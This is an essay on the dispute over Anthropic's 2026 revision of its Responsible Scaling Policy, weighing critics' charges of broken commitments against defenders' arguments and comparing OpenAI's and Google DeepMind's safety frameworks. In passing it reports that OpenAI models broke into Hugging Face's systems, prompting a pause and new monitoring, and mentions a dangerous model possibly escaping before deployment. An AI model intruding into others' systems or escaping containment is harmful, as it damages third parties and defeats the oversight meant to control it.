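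The critics also object to the timing. Ó hÉigeartaigh observes that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. One commenter compares the old policy to nuclear deterrence. A country threatens to retaliate so that nobody will strike first, even though retaliating after an attack may only do harm. The threat deters nobody if everyone knows the country will reconsider once it is attacked. A promise to pause might likewise have discouraged rivals from racing, but only if they believed Anthropic would keep it even when a pause looked pointless. If so, Anthropic can't fully defend itself by saying that a lone pause would achieve little in 2026, since a credible promise might have prevented that situation. The commenter isn't sure it would have, and Karnofsky has reason to doubt it because he thinks some rivals would welcome a pause.

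aysja also turns against Karnofsky his admission that the old policy put him under pressure to find models below the thresholds. To aysja, this casts doubt on whether Anthropic can govern itself at all, and yet the company responded by committing itself to less. The conflict between commercial success and safety will only grow as models become more powerful, and Anthropic has now given up the promise that would have stopped it from releasing a dangerous one. Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, of the sort people feel when they would rather not admit a mistake, and not pressure from executives. He doesn't think it implies a failure of governance. Perhaps not, but people design rules and outside checks partly because they expect decision-makers to feel this kind of pressure.

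### What Anthropic owes if it was right to change

According to Mowshowitz, almost nobody, even among people who want Anthropic to pause, thinks it should have followed the old policy into a pause that made no sense merely because it had said it would. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks it would be strange to do so because of the policy, since the company would seem to have made a foolish promise that forced it out of the race and then asked everyone else to stop too.

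Mowshowitz blames Anthropic both for breaking the promise and for making one it was bound to break. Habryka's account supports the second charge. He says he repeatedly told people, online and at events, that Anthropic could not protect its weights from state-backed hackers and would change the ASL-4 security requirement before it had to meet it. He says employees told him that he lacked the expertise and should defer to Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security. Karnofsky now agrees that the goal was out of reach, and writes that he already thought so in 2023, on the assumption that transformative AI would arrive very soon. If Habryka remembers these exchanges accurately, Anthropic's staff vouched for the promise after an outsider had correctly told them why the company would not keep it.

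The commentator 1a3orn noticed that critics of version 3 tend to talk about duties and broken promises, while its defenders talk about consequences. Habryka replied that both sides are right, and that it isn't hard to justify holding promise-breakers accountable in terms of consequences. Nobody outside Anthropic could stop it from rewriting the policy, but the prospect of public anger, which Mowshowitz calls the enforcement mechanism, could make it hesitate. If a company escapes that anger whenever it has good reasons, and judges those reasons itself, the anger won't restrain it. Mowshowitz therefore denies that being right excuses Anthropic from the consequences, although he thinks their severity should depend on the circumstances.

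Some critics, including Habryka, think the consequence of breaking promises is mainly that people stop believing new ones. When Thomas wrote that under version 3 Anthropic "is committed" to reporting in future on the gap between its internal and public models, Habryka objected that it was too soon to use that word again after the last commitments had gone so badly. He added that if the company failed to report, nobody could usefully accuse it of breaking a commitment, because its staff would point to Karnofsky's long explanation that the policy contains none. He and Mowshowitz prefer "intending". A reader of the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's article suggested "policy" as a compromise, because publicly adopting a policy means more than stating an intention, but everyone understands that a policy can change. In a follow-up article, Mowshowitz reasoned that the central principle of the new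 document is trust, since Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

Defenders reply that Anthropic at least announced the change before it had broken any rule. Mowshowitz thanks the company for this. GovAI initially reacted rather negatively to version 3, but on balance preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company would not follow. It is less clear how early Anthropic was honest. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when the company had decided that the commitments depended on a favourable environment. Thomas answered that there was no single moment, but that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 by January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had circulated more widely for at least three months. The board approved the changes only "very recently", according to Mowshowitz. So for about a year, outsiders relied on a policy that Anthropic's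 staff were already discussing how to replace. A company can't announce every proposal its staff debate, but Anthropic could have said that its central promise was under review.

Another reply is that harsh criticism of broken promises gives companies a reason to make none. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable. He wants critics to ask whether a change is good, not presume that it is bad. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter had lost all faith in Anthropic's public statements but was still distressed that critics punish the company for breaking safety promises more than they punish OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety".

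Mowshowitz can accept part of this, since he would rather hear no commitment than one the company does not mean. He and Karnofsky agree that Anthropic should make fewer promises than it did. But Mowshowitz thinks that the old, softly binding commitments, together with a record of treating breaches as serious, did a great deal for safety, and he hates to see them go. The reader's complaint about OpenAI hardly excuses Anthropic, though it is a reason to criticise companies for the promises they refuse to make as well as those they break.

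### The earlier understanding about the frontier

The critics' distrust predates version 3. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He and others also remember an older assurance that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, meaning roughly that it would not spur its rivals on by building models more powerful than theirs. Ruben Bloom, another member of the LessWrong community, says that Anthropic employees justifying their part in the race offered him this assurance in 2022 as a reason to worry less. By his account, the company later abandoned it, and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which became the new grounds for confidence, "too has caved."

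Habryka recalls that when he complained to Anthropic employees that the company had broken its word about the frontier, many denied that it had. In almost every conversation, he says, they contrasted any such vague promise with the policy, which they described as an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. If he is right, staff answered complaints about the earlier assurance by pointing to the policy, and they can no longer do so now that its commitment has lapsed.

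By April 2026, Mowshowitz was describing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as very clearly the frontier. Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has acknowledged in writing that rhetoric about not pushing the frontier mattered more than the policy in recruiting safety-minded staff.

The evidence for the promise comes mostly from private conversations. At least one outsider has described getting the same impression from a private talk with Amodei in October 2022. Habryka concedes that this evidence is ambiguous to anyone who was not there, but he says critics have "great receipts" for the policy. Mowshowitz allows that Anthropic may never have strictly promised anything, and that the message may have changed as people passed it on.

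Even if people remember the assurances accurately, it is unclear what Anthropic's employees meant by them. An employee who said that Anthropic would not push the frontier might have meant that it would never release the best model, that it would never be far ahead, or only that it had no such plans at the time. Anthropic has not stayed behind its rivals, but if the employee was only describing its plans, changing them broke no promise. Mowshowitz has a complaint that doesn't depend on the exact words. He says Anthropic should have known that people were making major life decisions based on this impression, and he saw no sign that anyone there corrected it. He is accusing the company of leaving a convenient belief uncorrected, which is less serious than breaking a promise.

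Two lapses, one of them poorly documented, are weak evidence of a pattern, but they would be stronger evidence if the critics had predicted the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, asked people to give him credit for calling the policy empty. A reader of Mowshowitz's article on LessWrong searched for a published prediction and found none. Another reader recalled Yudkowsky making several at a gathering in 2024, in front of more than thirty people. The first reader thought Mikhail Samin deserved more credit, because Samin had argued in writing in November 2025 that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. Habryka's forecast about ASL-4 is more informative than a general warning, because he named the requirement that Anthropic would drop and gave the reason.

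Several people changed their minds, mostly towards the critics. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose defence of the policy Habryka quotes, denies that he misdescribed it. But he says people should now put less weight on the theory behind such policies, because that theory depended on the policies becoming regulation. A participant in the same thread told Habryka that his view of these policies had "aged better than mine", but rejected much of what Habryka concluded from it. Rob Bensinger went further, writing that he might have predicted AI companies better if he had assumed that their staff would find shallow reasons to break promises.

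Mowshowitz judges the company less severely than its promises. He credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in a dispute with the US Department of War. He writes that he has more hope for a stand a company takes now than for one it says it will take later.

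## The case that the revisions show the weakness of voluntary policies

Anthropic's revisions may show little about Anthropic in particular if any AI company's promise about the future is worth less than a stand it takes today. On this reading, competition would have pushed any company in Anthropic's position to loosen a policy that no outsider could enforce.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set out much of this view in May 2025, in an online discussion of version 2.2, where he was mainly criticising the change to the security standard. When another participant dismissed policies like Anthropic's as public relations, he agreed that this one was mostly toothless. On questions of judgement, such as whether Anthropic had adequately addressed the risk from misaligned models, he expected the standard to be whatever Amodei and Kaplan found reasonable. If the company could not meet even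 that standard, he expected its leaders to do what they thought best, which might mean manoeuvring within the rules, editing them in ways they could defend, or loosening them openly and pointing to rivals with worse precautions. He did not expect them to breach procedure clearly and deliberately.

Nine months later, Anthropic loosened the policy openly and cited its rivals. Greenblatt had also expected it to end up with transparency rules that would at least let people see whether the leadership or reasonable outsiders thought the risk was large. The Risk Reports have roughly that purpose. He deserves credit for both forecasts, though the exit clause was already a sign that the policy might be loosened.

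Greenblatt said that Anthropic's employees did not see the policy as public relations, and guessed that Amodei didn't either. The other participant answered that a policy can function as public relations without anyone intending it. Greenblatt also doubted that ordinary employees could change high-stakes decisions by pressuring the leadership. Karnofsky's account of staff defending the jailbreak protections doesn't contradict this, because the leadership had already backed that goal.

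A third participant thought the integrity of Anthropic's staff could not withstand the incentives they faced. In this person's view, they work at an institution with enormous financial reasons to believe that rapid progress is inevitable, that alignment is probably solvable and that beating China is a top priority. They also can't discuss most details of their work with outsiders, who might correct them. If so, they could revise the policy for reasons they sincerely believe, and neither their sincerity nor their arguments would do much to reassure an outsider.

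### Why critics expected it

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the institutional argument the same month, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic judges its own compliance, faces no penalty for a breach beyond damage to its reputation, and can change the rules through a process it designed. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that the company could not update the policy "at any time", because changes needed the board's approval and consultation with the LTBT. That process can prevent a careless change, but it is less likely to stop one that the chief executive and the board both think the company needs.

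Lovely also reported that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told him in February 2024 that voluntary governance works only for a while. The researcher expected competitive pressure to take over as AI neared human level. After version 3 appeared, Lovely called self-regulation "a farce", in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, and wrote that AI companies are more alike than different. He still credited Anthropic with standing up to authoritarianism. In his view, a company that has decided its participation makes the race better can never decide to leave.

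Yudkowsky makes the broader claim that, as far as he can recall, AI companies have broken every promise to do something safe and expensive later, as soon as it came due. His one exception is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google in return for an ethics board, though Yudkowsky says Google then broke its side of the deal. He wants people to judge his cynicism by how things end up, not by new promises or early signs of hope. This is a fair warning against premature praise, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because a company that has kept a promise so far may still break it.

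Chris Painter of METR thinks Anthropic moved its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models, and he takes this as further evidence that society is unprepared. Even a company with no rivals would have had trouble with rules that depended on tests nobody could interpret, and so would a regulator. Critics who conclude that governments should take over from voluntary policies therefore need better tests as well as better enforcement.

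### What "trustworthy" means

In the discussion with Greenblatt, the participant who worried about incentives also objected to measuring trust on a single scale. This person expected Anthropic's leaders to talk more sensibly than most people about the next five years, and still expected them to give way under commercial pressure. Greenblatt defended an overall measure, because the leaders of such a company might one day hold a great deal of open-ended power, and it would then matter whether giving it to them was good on the whole. Arguments about the policy are easier to follow, though, if we separate three qualities:

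- **Keeping one's word** means doing what one led other people to expect.
- **Candour** means being honest about what one plans to do, including when the plan changes.
- **Sound judgement** means making decisions that an informed outsider would endorse.

Version 3.0 counts against Anthropic's record of keeping its word, at least with people whom employees had told that the policy was binding. It counts partly in favour of the company's candour, because Anthropic announced the change in advance, though only after about a year of internal discussion. Whether it shows sound judgement depends on what one thinks Anthropic would achieve by pausing alone. Someone who favours racing should think better of the company's judgement, and someone who wants it to stop will probably think worse.

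Whether Anthropic has kept its word depends on which commitments are counted. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee, maintains that the company has followed whatever policy was in force and will continue to. He admits that its record looks quite bad if the count includes everything people believed it had permanently promised. Greenblatt's forecast is consistent with both statements, because a company can follow every rule in its policy without being restrained by it if it can change the rules first.

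A company can also be reliable or candid without being safe. It can easily keep its word if it promises almost nothing, and it can be open about a reckless plan.

### How much a revision should change one's mind

Simple arithmetic, with probabilities invented for illustration, shows when a revision is strong evidence. Suppose there are 200 AI companies and half are trustworthy, in whichever sense we have chosen, so our initial estimate that any one company is trustworthy is 50 per cent. Suppose also that a trustworthy company has a 60 per cent chance of revising its policy within a few years, and an untrustworthy one has a 90 per cent chance. Then 60 trustworthy companies and 90 untrustworthy ones will revise. Because 60 of those 150 companies are trustworthy, learning that a company has revised its policy should lower our estimate from 50 to 40 per cent.

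Now suppose a company weakens a safeguard just before it would have applied. If 10 of the trustworthy companies and 50 of the untrustworthy ones would do this, then 10 of the 60 companies that would do it, or about 17 per cent, are trustworthy. The table adds two more cases.

| What the company does | Probability if trustworthy | Probability if untrustworthy | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
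| Revises its policy in some way | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Weakens a safeguard just before it applies | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Strengthens a safeguard at a cost to itself | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Makes a change that competition forces on nearly everyone | 0.95 | 0.99 | 49% |

The estimate depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Nearly every company eventually revises a document like this, so a revision alone does little to distinguish trustworthy companies from untrustworthy ones. The timing and direction of the revision help more, because a trustworthy company has little reason to weaken a rule in the last few days before it applies, and an untrustworthy one has little reason to strengthen a rule that costs it money.

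Disclosure also affects how much trust a company loses. Suppose that, among companies that weaken a safeguard at the last moment, a trustworthy one would prominently announce the change with probability 0.8 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.4. An announcement would then raise the estimated probability that the company is trustworthy from 17 to about 29 per cent, still well below the estimate before it weakened the safeguard.

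The last row of the table shows the structural reading, in which competition forces almost every company to make the change. In that case, we learn hardly anything about the character of the company that made it, but we should expect about 97 per cent of such promises to fail. Mowshowitz similarly writes that an inevitable betrayal may sting less, but it also means that the company will betray you again. Yudkowsky says he never put any faith in the policy, so he had almost nothing to revise when it changed, while a reader who had trusted Anthropic because of the policy had much more to reconsider.

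Repeating the same calculation for every version can mislead, because it counts much of the evidence more than once. Several of the eight revisions Anthropic made between version 1.0 and version 3.4 had the same causes, and some corrected or clarified earlier ones. If we treated all eight as separate evidence, each with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, our estimate would fall below 4 per cent.

The probabilities also depend on which quality we are judging. Someone who thinks a lone pause would be pointless might say that a company with sound judgement had a 0.9 probability of making the changes in version 3.0, and a company without it had a 0.6 probability. The estimated probability that Anthropic has sound judgement would then rise to 60 per cent, even though the same changes would lower the estimated probability that it keeps its word.

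### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind did

Outsiders can check whether a change is typical by looking at other developers' policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with published policies of this kind when Anthropic's was at version 2.2. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are two of the closest comparisons, and both have policies that explicitly take rivals' behaviour into account.

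OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's exit clause in version 2.2 was looser in some ways, because it applied even when a rival was only about to cross a threshold and did not require Anthropic to remain more protective than that rival. But it required Anthropic to argue for government regulation, which OpenAI's conditions did not.

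When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it routinely considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that if similar models have few protections, releasing a Google DeepMind model probably adds little risk. The company can also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if this matches the security of comparable models. Like version 3.0 before it, the framework warns that some safeguards will work for society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them.

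So three leading developers have decided that their safeguards may depend on those of their rivals, as the structural reading predicts. But some of the similarity may come from imitation, because the developers also read one another's policies. OpenAI acknowledges that it took from Anthropic the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which dangers to track. Such imitation would also be evidence that voluntary policies can spread useful practices, even if they fail to enforce commitments.

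The companies have not always moved in the same direction. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. In version 3.1, it raised its recommended security against misuse from RAND's SL2 to what it calls Security Level 2+, which adds protections against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, as a GovAI researcher explains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). Anthropic had narrowed its own protection against insiders eleven months earlier. Because Google DeepMind started from a lower level, the change doesn't show that its security is better, but it does show that competition left a company some room to strengthen the kind of safeguard Anthropic had weakened.

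Another participant in the discussion with Greenblatt trusted Google DeepMind slightly more than Anthropic, reasoning that Google's incentives should not get much worse because it already has the money, computing power and staff to build advanced AI, and that a large corporation is more likely to comply with regulation. On this argument, the pressure depends on a company's position in the race, and we shouldn't expect every competitor to respond the same way.

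OpenAI has since had to apply its strictest rule. It had promised to halt development of any model that reached "Critical", its framework's level for the most dangerous capabilities, until it had specified suitable safeguards. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, it still had not updated the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was changing its rules as its models approached the most important thresholds.

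But OpenAI also slowed down. In July, some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some of the company's training and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. It restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

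Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends partly on when the promise took effect. If it applied only once OpenAI had formally assigned the level, the company had specified its safeguards in time. If it applied from 7 August, when OpenAI first thought that Astra might qualify, the company did not halt completely, because some Astra training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI decided both when the model qualified and when the safeguards were sufficient, so Lovely's objection to self-regulation applies too.

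The episode counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's generalisation, because OpenAI did the safe thing even though it was expensive. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It is harder to credit the framework, because the two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and a company with no framework might also have paused after such an embarrassing incident.

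### Whether Anthropic is punished for publishing its changes

Defenders sometimes complain that Anthropic suffers for its openness, because critics can compare versions of its policy and find what it weakened, while companies with vaguer policies attract less attention. The complaint has some merit. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 revision, the reviewer wished OpenAI had said which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand, and credited the idea to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had published such a list, so readers noticed when it became shorter, which they could not have done if Anthropic had kept it private.

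Google DeepMind's framework raises a similar problem. If its existing rules let the company judge a lower level of security adequate, it can relax a safeguard without revising anything. An outsider who counts weakened promises will tend to rank the company with the most explicit promises last. Greenblatt avoided this mistake when he criticised Anthropic, writing that other companies mostly had worse policies. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to need ASL-3 safeguards, and that they had much weaker protections.

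Still, critics did not attack Anthropic for publishing its changes. Greenblatt thanked the company for its page of updates, and the participant who called such policies public relations counted the page as a small point in Anthropic's favour. Lovely complained that Anthropic had not made one change prominent enough. Other developers attract criticism too. OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but Fortune (2025) reported objections to the framework's clause about competitors.

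It is difficult to tell whether critics are harder on Anthropic overall, because some of their criticism is never published. Greenblatt said that writing criticism took a lot of time and had enough downsides for him that he had kept some specific concerns about AI companies to himself, and he suspected others did the same. The complaint that critics are harder on Anthropic is a good reason to compare companies by the protections they have and to give credit for disclosure separately, but it doesn't make a weakened safeguard any stronger.

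### Should Anthropic have seen it coming?

Anthropic is still at fault on the structural reading. If any company would have given way under this pressure, a company that understood the pressure should not have promised to resist it. Lovely writes that it was "extremely foreseeable" that Anthropic would be unable to keep its promises. Its founders were in a good position to know, because they had left OpenAI after becoming disillusioned with its leadership. On this view, making the promise in 2023 was Anthropic's worst decision, worse than withdrawing it in 2026.

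The exit clause supports the objection because it shows that Anthropic had considered competition in advance. Mowshowitz thinks a company should say so if its commitment depends on what others do. He grants that Anthropic did not entirely hide this condition, but says it presented the condition as an emergency exception, when its real position turned out to be closer to holding back only if everyone relevant agreed to do the same.

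The best reply is that Anthropic was trying to solve a coordination problem. Somebody had to go first, and when the other companies did not follow with equally firm commitments, it was reasonable to admit that the attempt had failed. Mowshowitz takes this argument seriously but thinks it supports a different promise. If Anthropic had said from the start that it would hold back only if its rivals did, they would have had more reason to join, and nobody could have accused it of betrayal later. But employees, legislators and the public might have found a conditional promise much less impressive.

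Thomas sees the failure as a partial success, because one reason to try out rules as voluntary commitments is to discover whether they work before anyone writes them into law. Precise thresholds set years in advance worked badly, and regulation built on them might have provoked a backlash that made later safety laws harder to pass. This is a reasonable defence of running the experiment, but a weaker defence of Anthropic, because the company's employees did not describe the policy as an experiment when people asked them whether it was binding.

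## What Anthropic had committed itself to

Robert Long, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks part of the quarrel with Anthropic's employees is about the word "commitment". The word can mean at least three things. Suppose a new Claude model crosses a threshold before the safeguards it needs are ready.

- If Anthropic promised never to weaken its rule, it must stop, and rewriting the rule first would itself break the promise.
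- If Anthropic promised to follow the rule while it stood, it must stop unless it has already changed the rule by the proper procedure.
- If Anthropic only stated its present intention, people can expect it to stop, but it breaks no promise by changing its mind.

Whether Version 3.0 broke a promise depends largely on what Anthropic wrote and what its employees told people it meant. It did if Anthropic had promised never to weaken the rule, but not if Anthropic had promised only to follow the rule while it was in force, because the company changed the rule before declaring that any model had crossed the thresholds in question.

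### The pause commitment in version 1.0

In the best-known sentence of version 1.0, set in bold on the second page, Anthropic wrote that following its scheme of safety levels implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The commitment applied whenever the company's ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the corresponding level.

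The "and/or" reflects two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to stop training a model if it lacked the containment measures, such as protection for the weights, because a dangerous model can do harm even before deployment if someone steals it or it escapes. If Anthropic lacked only the deployment measures, which were required before customers or staff could use the model, it could finish training but had to hold the model back.

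In its list of initial commitments, Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the containment measures in place. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

A footnote in the same document is relevant to whether a rival's behaviour could excuse Anthropic. The company measured the danger of a model against what people could already do without advanced AI, for example with search engines. It accepted that a model might later need weaker safeguards if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count information that people could get from other companies' language models. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote, the fact that other models posed a catastrophic risk did not make it acceptable for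 its own to do so. aysja quotes this line to criticise version 3. The footnote is about how to classify a model, not when the company may amend its policy, but the reason Anthropic gave for it applies just as well to amendments.

Anthropic was equally open that the policy would change. In the first paragraph it described a framework that would evolve over time, and it later promised updates, including "course corrections to existing levels and safety measures". It expected its early thoughts about ASL-4 and above to bear little resemblance to the final version. No reader in September 2023 could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would never alter a requirement. But the reason it gave for making changes was that it would learn more. It also hoped that the broad framework of levels would last, even for extremely powerful AI, while the contents of the levels changed.

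Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. Mowshowitz complains that the language in version 1.0 set a much higher bar for altering commitments than Anthropic eventually applied. Both can be right, since the company could have foreseen loosening its rules because of rivals and still have led readers to think it would do so only in extreme circumstances.

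Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the pause in more practical terms. If the company could not protect a model that needed ASL-3 security, even with interim measures, it would delete the weights. Until the required security was in place, it would compare any new model in training with the one that had triggered the requirement, and pause training if the new model's effective compute was equal or greater. Anthropic also promised to prepare procedures for pausing training, test them in exercises, and warn staff that pauses could happen. It said the strongest restrictions should rarely be necessary because interim measures would usually be enough.

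### How Anthropic could change the policy

Section 7.1.7 of version 2.2 set out how Anthropic could amend the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose a change, and the board of directors would approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect and record the differences in a changelog.

This procedure allows changes for any reason, and they can take effect as soon as they are published. The trust can advise against an amendment but cannot veto it, though it has some indirect influence because it elects part of the board. The two officers who propose amendments also decide what the policy means where its wording is unintentionally ambiguous.

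Mowshowitz sees little reason to have much confidence in the trust, given its composition and Anthropic's past actions, although he would rather have it than not. The powers Anthropic gave the trust in version 3.2 do not include approving changes to the policy itself.

Karnofsky rejects the suggestion that Anthropic can revise the policy at any time. He spent about a year pushing for version 3, and he would like future revisions to meet some resistance, though somewhat less than this one did. That year of argument was a real obstacle, but it took place inside the company, where outsiders could not contribute, and nothing in section 7.1.7 guarantees that the next revision will take as long.

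### The exit clause

Anthropic put the exit clause in a footnote to section 7.1.7. The company reasoned that if a rival passed or neared a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic's own models would add little to the danger. In that case, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

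METR's 2023 proposal required a developer to exhaust other remedies, including advocacy for regulation, before lowering its safeguards. Anthropic's clause allowed the company to lower its safeguards before it began that advocacy. Anthropic also did not specify who would decide whether a rival's safeguards were inadequate, and Karnofsky himself says that it is very hard to know the state of competitors' protections.

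Critics can argue that the clause making an exception for reckless rivals implied that the requirements held in all other cases, since Anthropic would not have needed the exception if it could lower its safeguards whenever the board agreed. A defender can reply that the clause was there to attach duties to one foreseeable kind of change and to warn people about it. The wording is compatible with both views. In February 2026, instead of invoking the clause, Anthropic used its general power of amendment, which did not require it to show that any particular rival had crossed a threshold.

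### What Anthropic's employees said about it

Anthropic's public descriptions of the policy varied in strength. In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2023) described protocols it was adopting to help manage risk. The same day, Hatfield-Dodds (2023), an Anthropic employee, wrote on the Alignment Forum that he was delighted the company had "formally committed" to the policy.

The company also described the policy to the British government, which was encouraging developers to adopt such measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* said the company was "unilaterally adopting" its protocols, and that the commitment to pause was perhaps their most notable aspect. "Unilaterally" may mean only that Anthropic was not waiting for others to go first, since it also wanted every frontier developer to adopt a similar policy. But this emphasis on pausing is in tension with Karnofsky's view that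 a voluntary pause was never a core goal, though he was describing his own aims.

Critics most often quote a public exchange from 2023, in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause", for how long, or which safeguards would allow it to continue. Hubinger replied that the critic clearly had not read the policy, and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". He quoted the sentence in bold, said the conditions for a pause were very clear, and pointed out that the security requirements alone could trigger one.

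Habryka brought the exchange up again in 2026 as an example of how employees routinely talked. Hubinger answered that he had been correcting a claim about the policy's text. He said the policy did show where the lines were, and the critic had not raised the separate possibility that Anthropic might move them. Habryka took the word "actually" to show that the critic wanted to know what Anthropic would do. In his view, the most important condition for a pause had turned out to be whether the company's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy. He thought Hubinger's answer had left this out. Another participant agreed that nobody should use "commit" to mean "commit unless we change our mind", particularly in reply to the critic's question.

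Hubinger's explanation fairly describes what he literally said, but it fits less well with his prediction, reported by Mowshowitz, that there was a substantial chance the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Someone who expects a rule to force a pause must expect the company to keep the rule at least until it becomes burdensome. The prediction suggests that Hubinger believed the policy would bind Anthropic, which makes it less likely that he was misleading anyone on purpose. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether such a pause would happen, and he notes that its terms made no exception for a change in the policy. By April 2026, the market price implied a chance of about zero.

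Habryka's other evidence is his memory of those dozen or more private conversations. He says employees told him that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights from state-backed hackers. The one reservation he remembers is that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what made such policies effective. He is sure nobody told him that the company was committed only if its competitors adopted similar policies.

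Outsiders cannot check these conversations, and Habryka is a persistent critic of the company. But his account is consistent with the public record. Hatfield-Dodds marked his agreement with Hubinger's forum comment, and Karnofsky concedes that the company gave people that impression. So the private testimony mainly adds how often and how firmly employees said this.

Karnofsky's earlier writing was more guarded. His report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* described companies promising to delay development or deployment, if needed, until their safeguards were ready. One participant in the 2026 discussion thought it would be strange if he had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". But later in the report he recommended escape clauses, with sample wording that would let a company stop adhering to the commitments if a developer that ignored them was close to building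 more capable models. That wording is looser than the clause Anthropic adopted, which also required the rival to pose a serious risk.

Another participant suggested that Karnofsky's views could have been consistent all along. He may have opposed a company pausing alone and still wanted policies to include the threat of such a pause, because it would push companies to prepare. This was only a guess about what Karnofsky believed. If it is right, he was candid with people who read his essays, but someone who read only the policy would have taken the threat more seriously than he did.

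### Ó hÉigeartaigh's question and Thomas's answer

Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and whether it had told its staff. He also made claims about how the company had used the commitments with critics, recruits and governments. He asked whether Thomas, if he did not dispute these claims, thought the company had met an acceptable standard of ethics and transparency.

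Thomas thought the question about timing assumed more formality than there had been. He wrote that no version of the policy was particularly clear about what a "commitment" meant in a document that Anthropic expected to amend, or about what was at stake in violating one. The early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". Staff had no secret internal text that resolved them, and relied on the drafters' intentions, something like case law, and their understanding of what would reasonably reduce risk.

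Thomas partly agreed about the alleged uses, with some qualifications. He thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's comment out of context, because it made no particular claim about how strong the commitments were. He regretted whatever part he had played in recruitment that the policy had helped, though he recalled being fairly open that he thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause alone. He blamed the failure to turn such commitments into regulation partly on changing politics and limited uptake by other companies. He also asked Ó hÉigeartaigh how Anthropic's way of describing the commitments had made regulation less likely. On investment, he said only that the company's Series A, an early funding round, took place well before the policy existed.

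He conceded that Anthropic had made the commitments sound too ironclad, and this applies to much of the text of version 1.0 as well as to what employees said in 2023 and 2024. That weakens the defence that critics relied on loose talk and did not read the document. His concession is compatible with his point about ambiguity, since a document can sound firm without defining how firm it is. When a contract is ambiguous in this way, courts often prefer the reading less favourable to the party that drafted it. The policy was not a contract, but the same reasoning applies because only Anthropic could have removed the ambiguity.

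### Which promise the evidence supports

The written record best supports the view that Anthropic had promised to follow the policy while it was in force. Anthropic set up a channel for employees to report breaches anonymously, promised to protect them from retaliation, and planned to have outsiders review about once a year whether it had followed its procedures. In October 2024 it published a list of its lapses, which included finishing one round of tests three days late. It would have had little reason to treat a three-day delay as a failure of compliance if the policy had only stated its intentions.

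Anthropic stated in every version that it could revise the policy. The record does not show a written promise never to weaken the pause commitment, and critics who say the policy contained one are mistaken.

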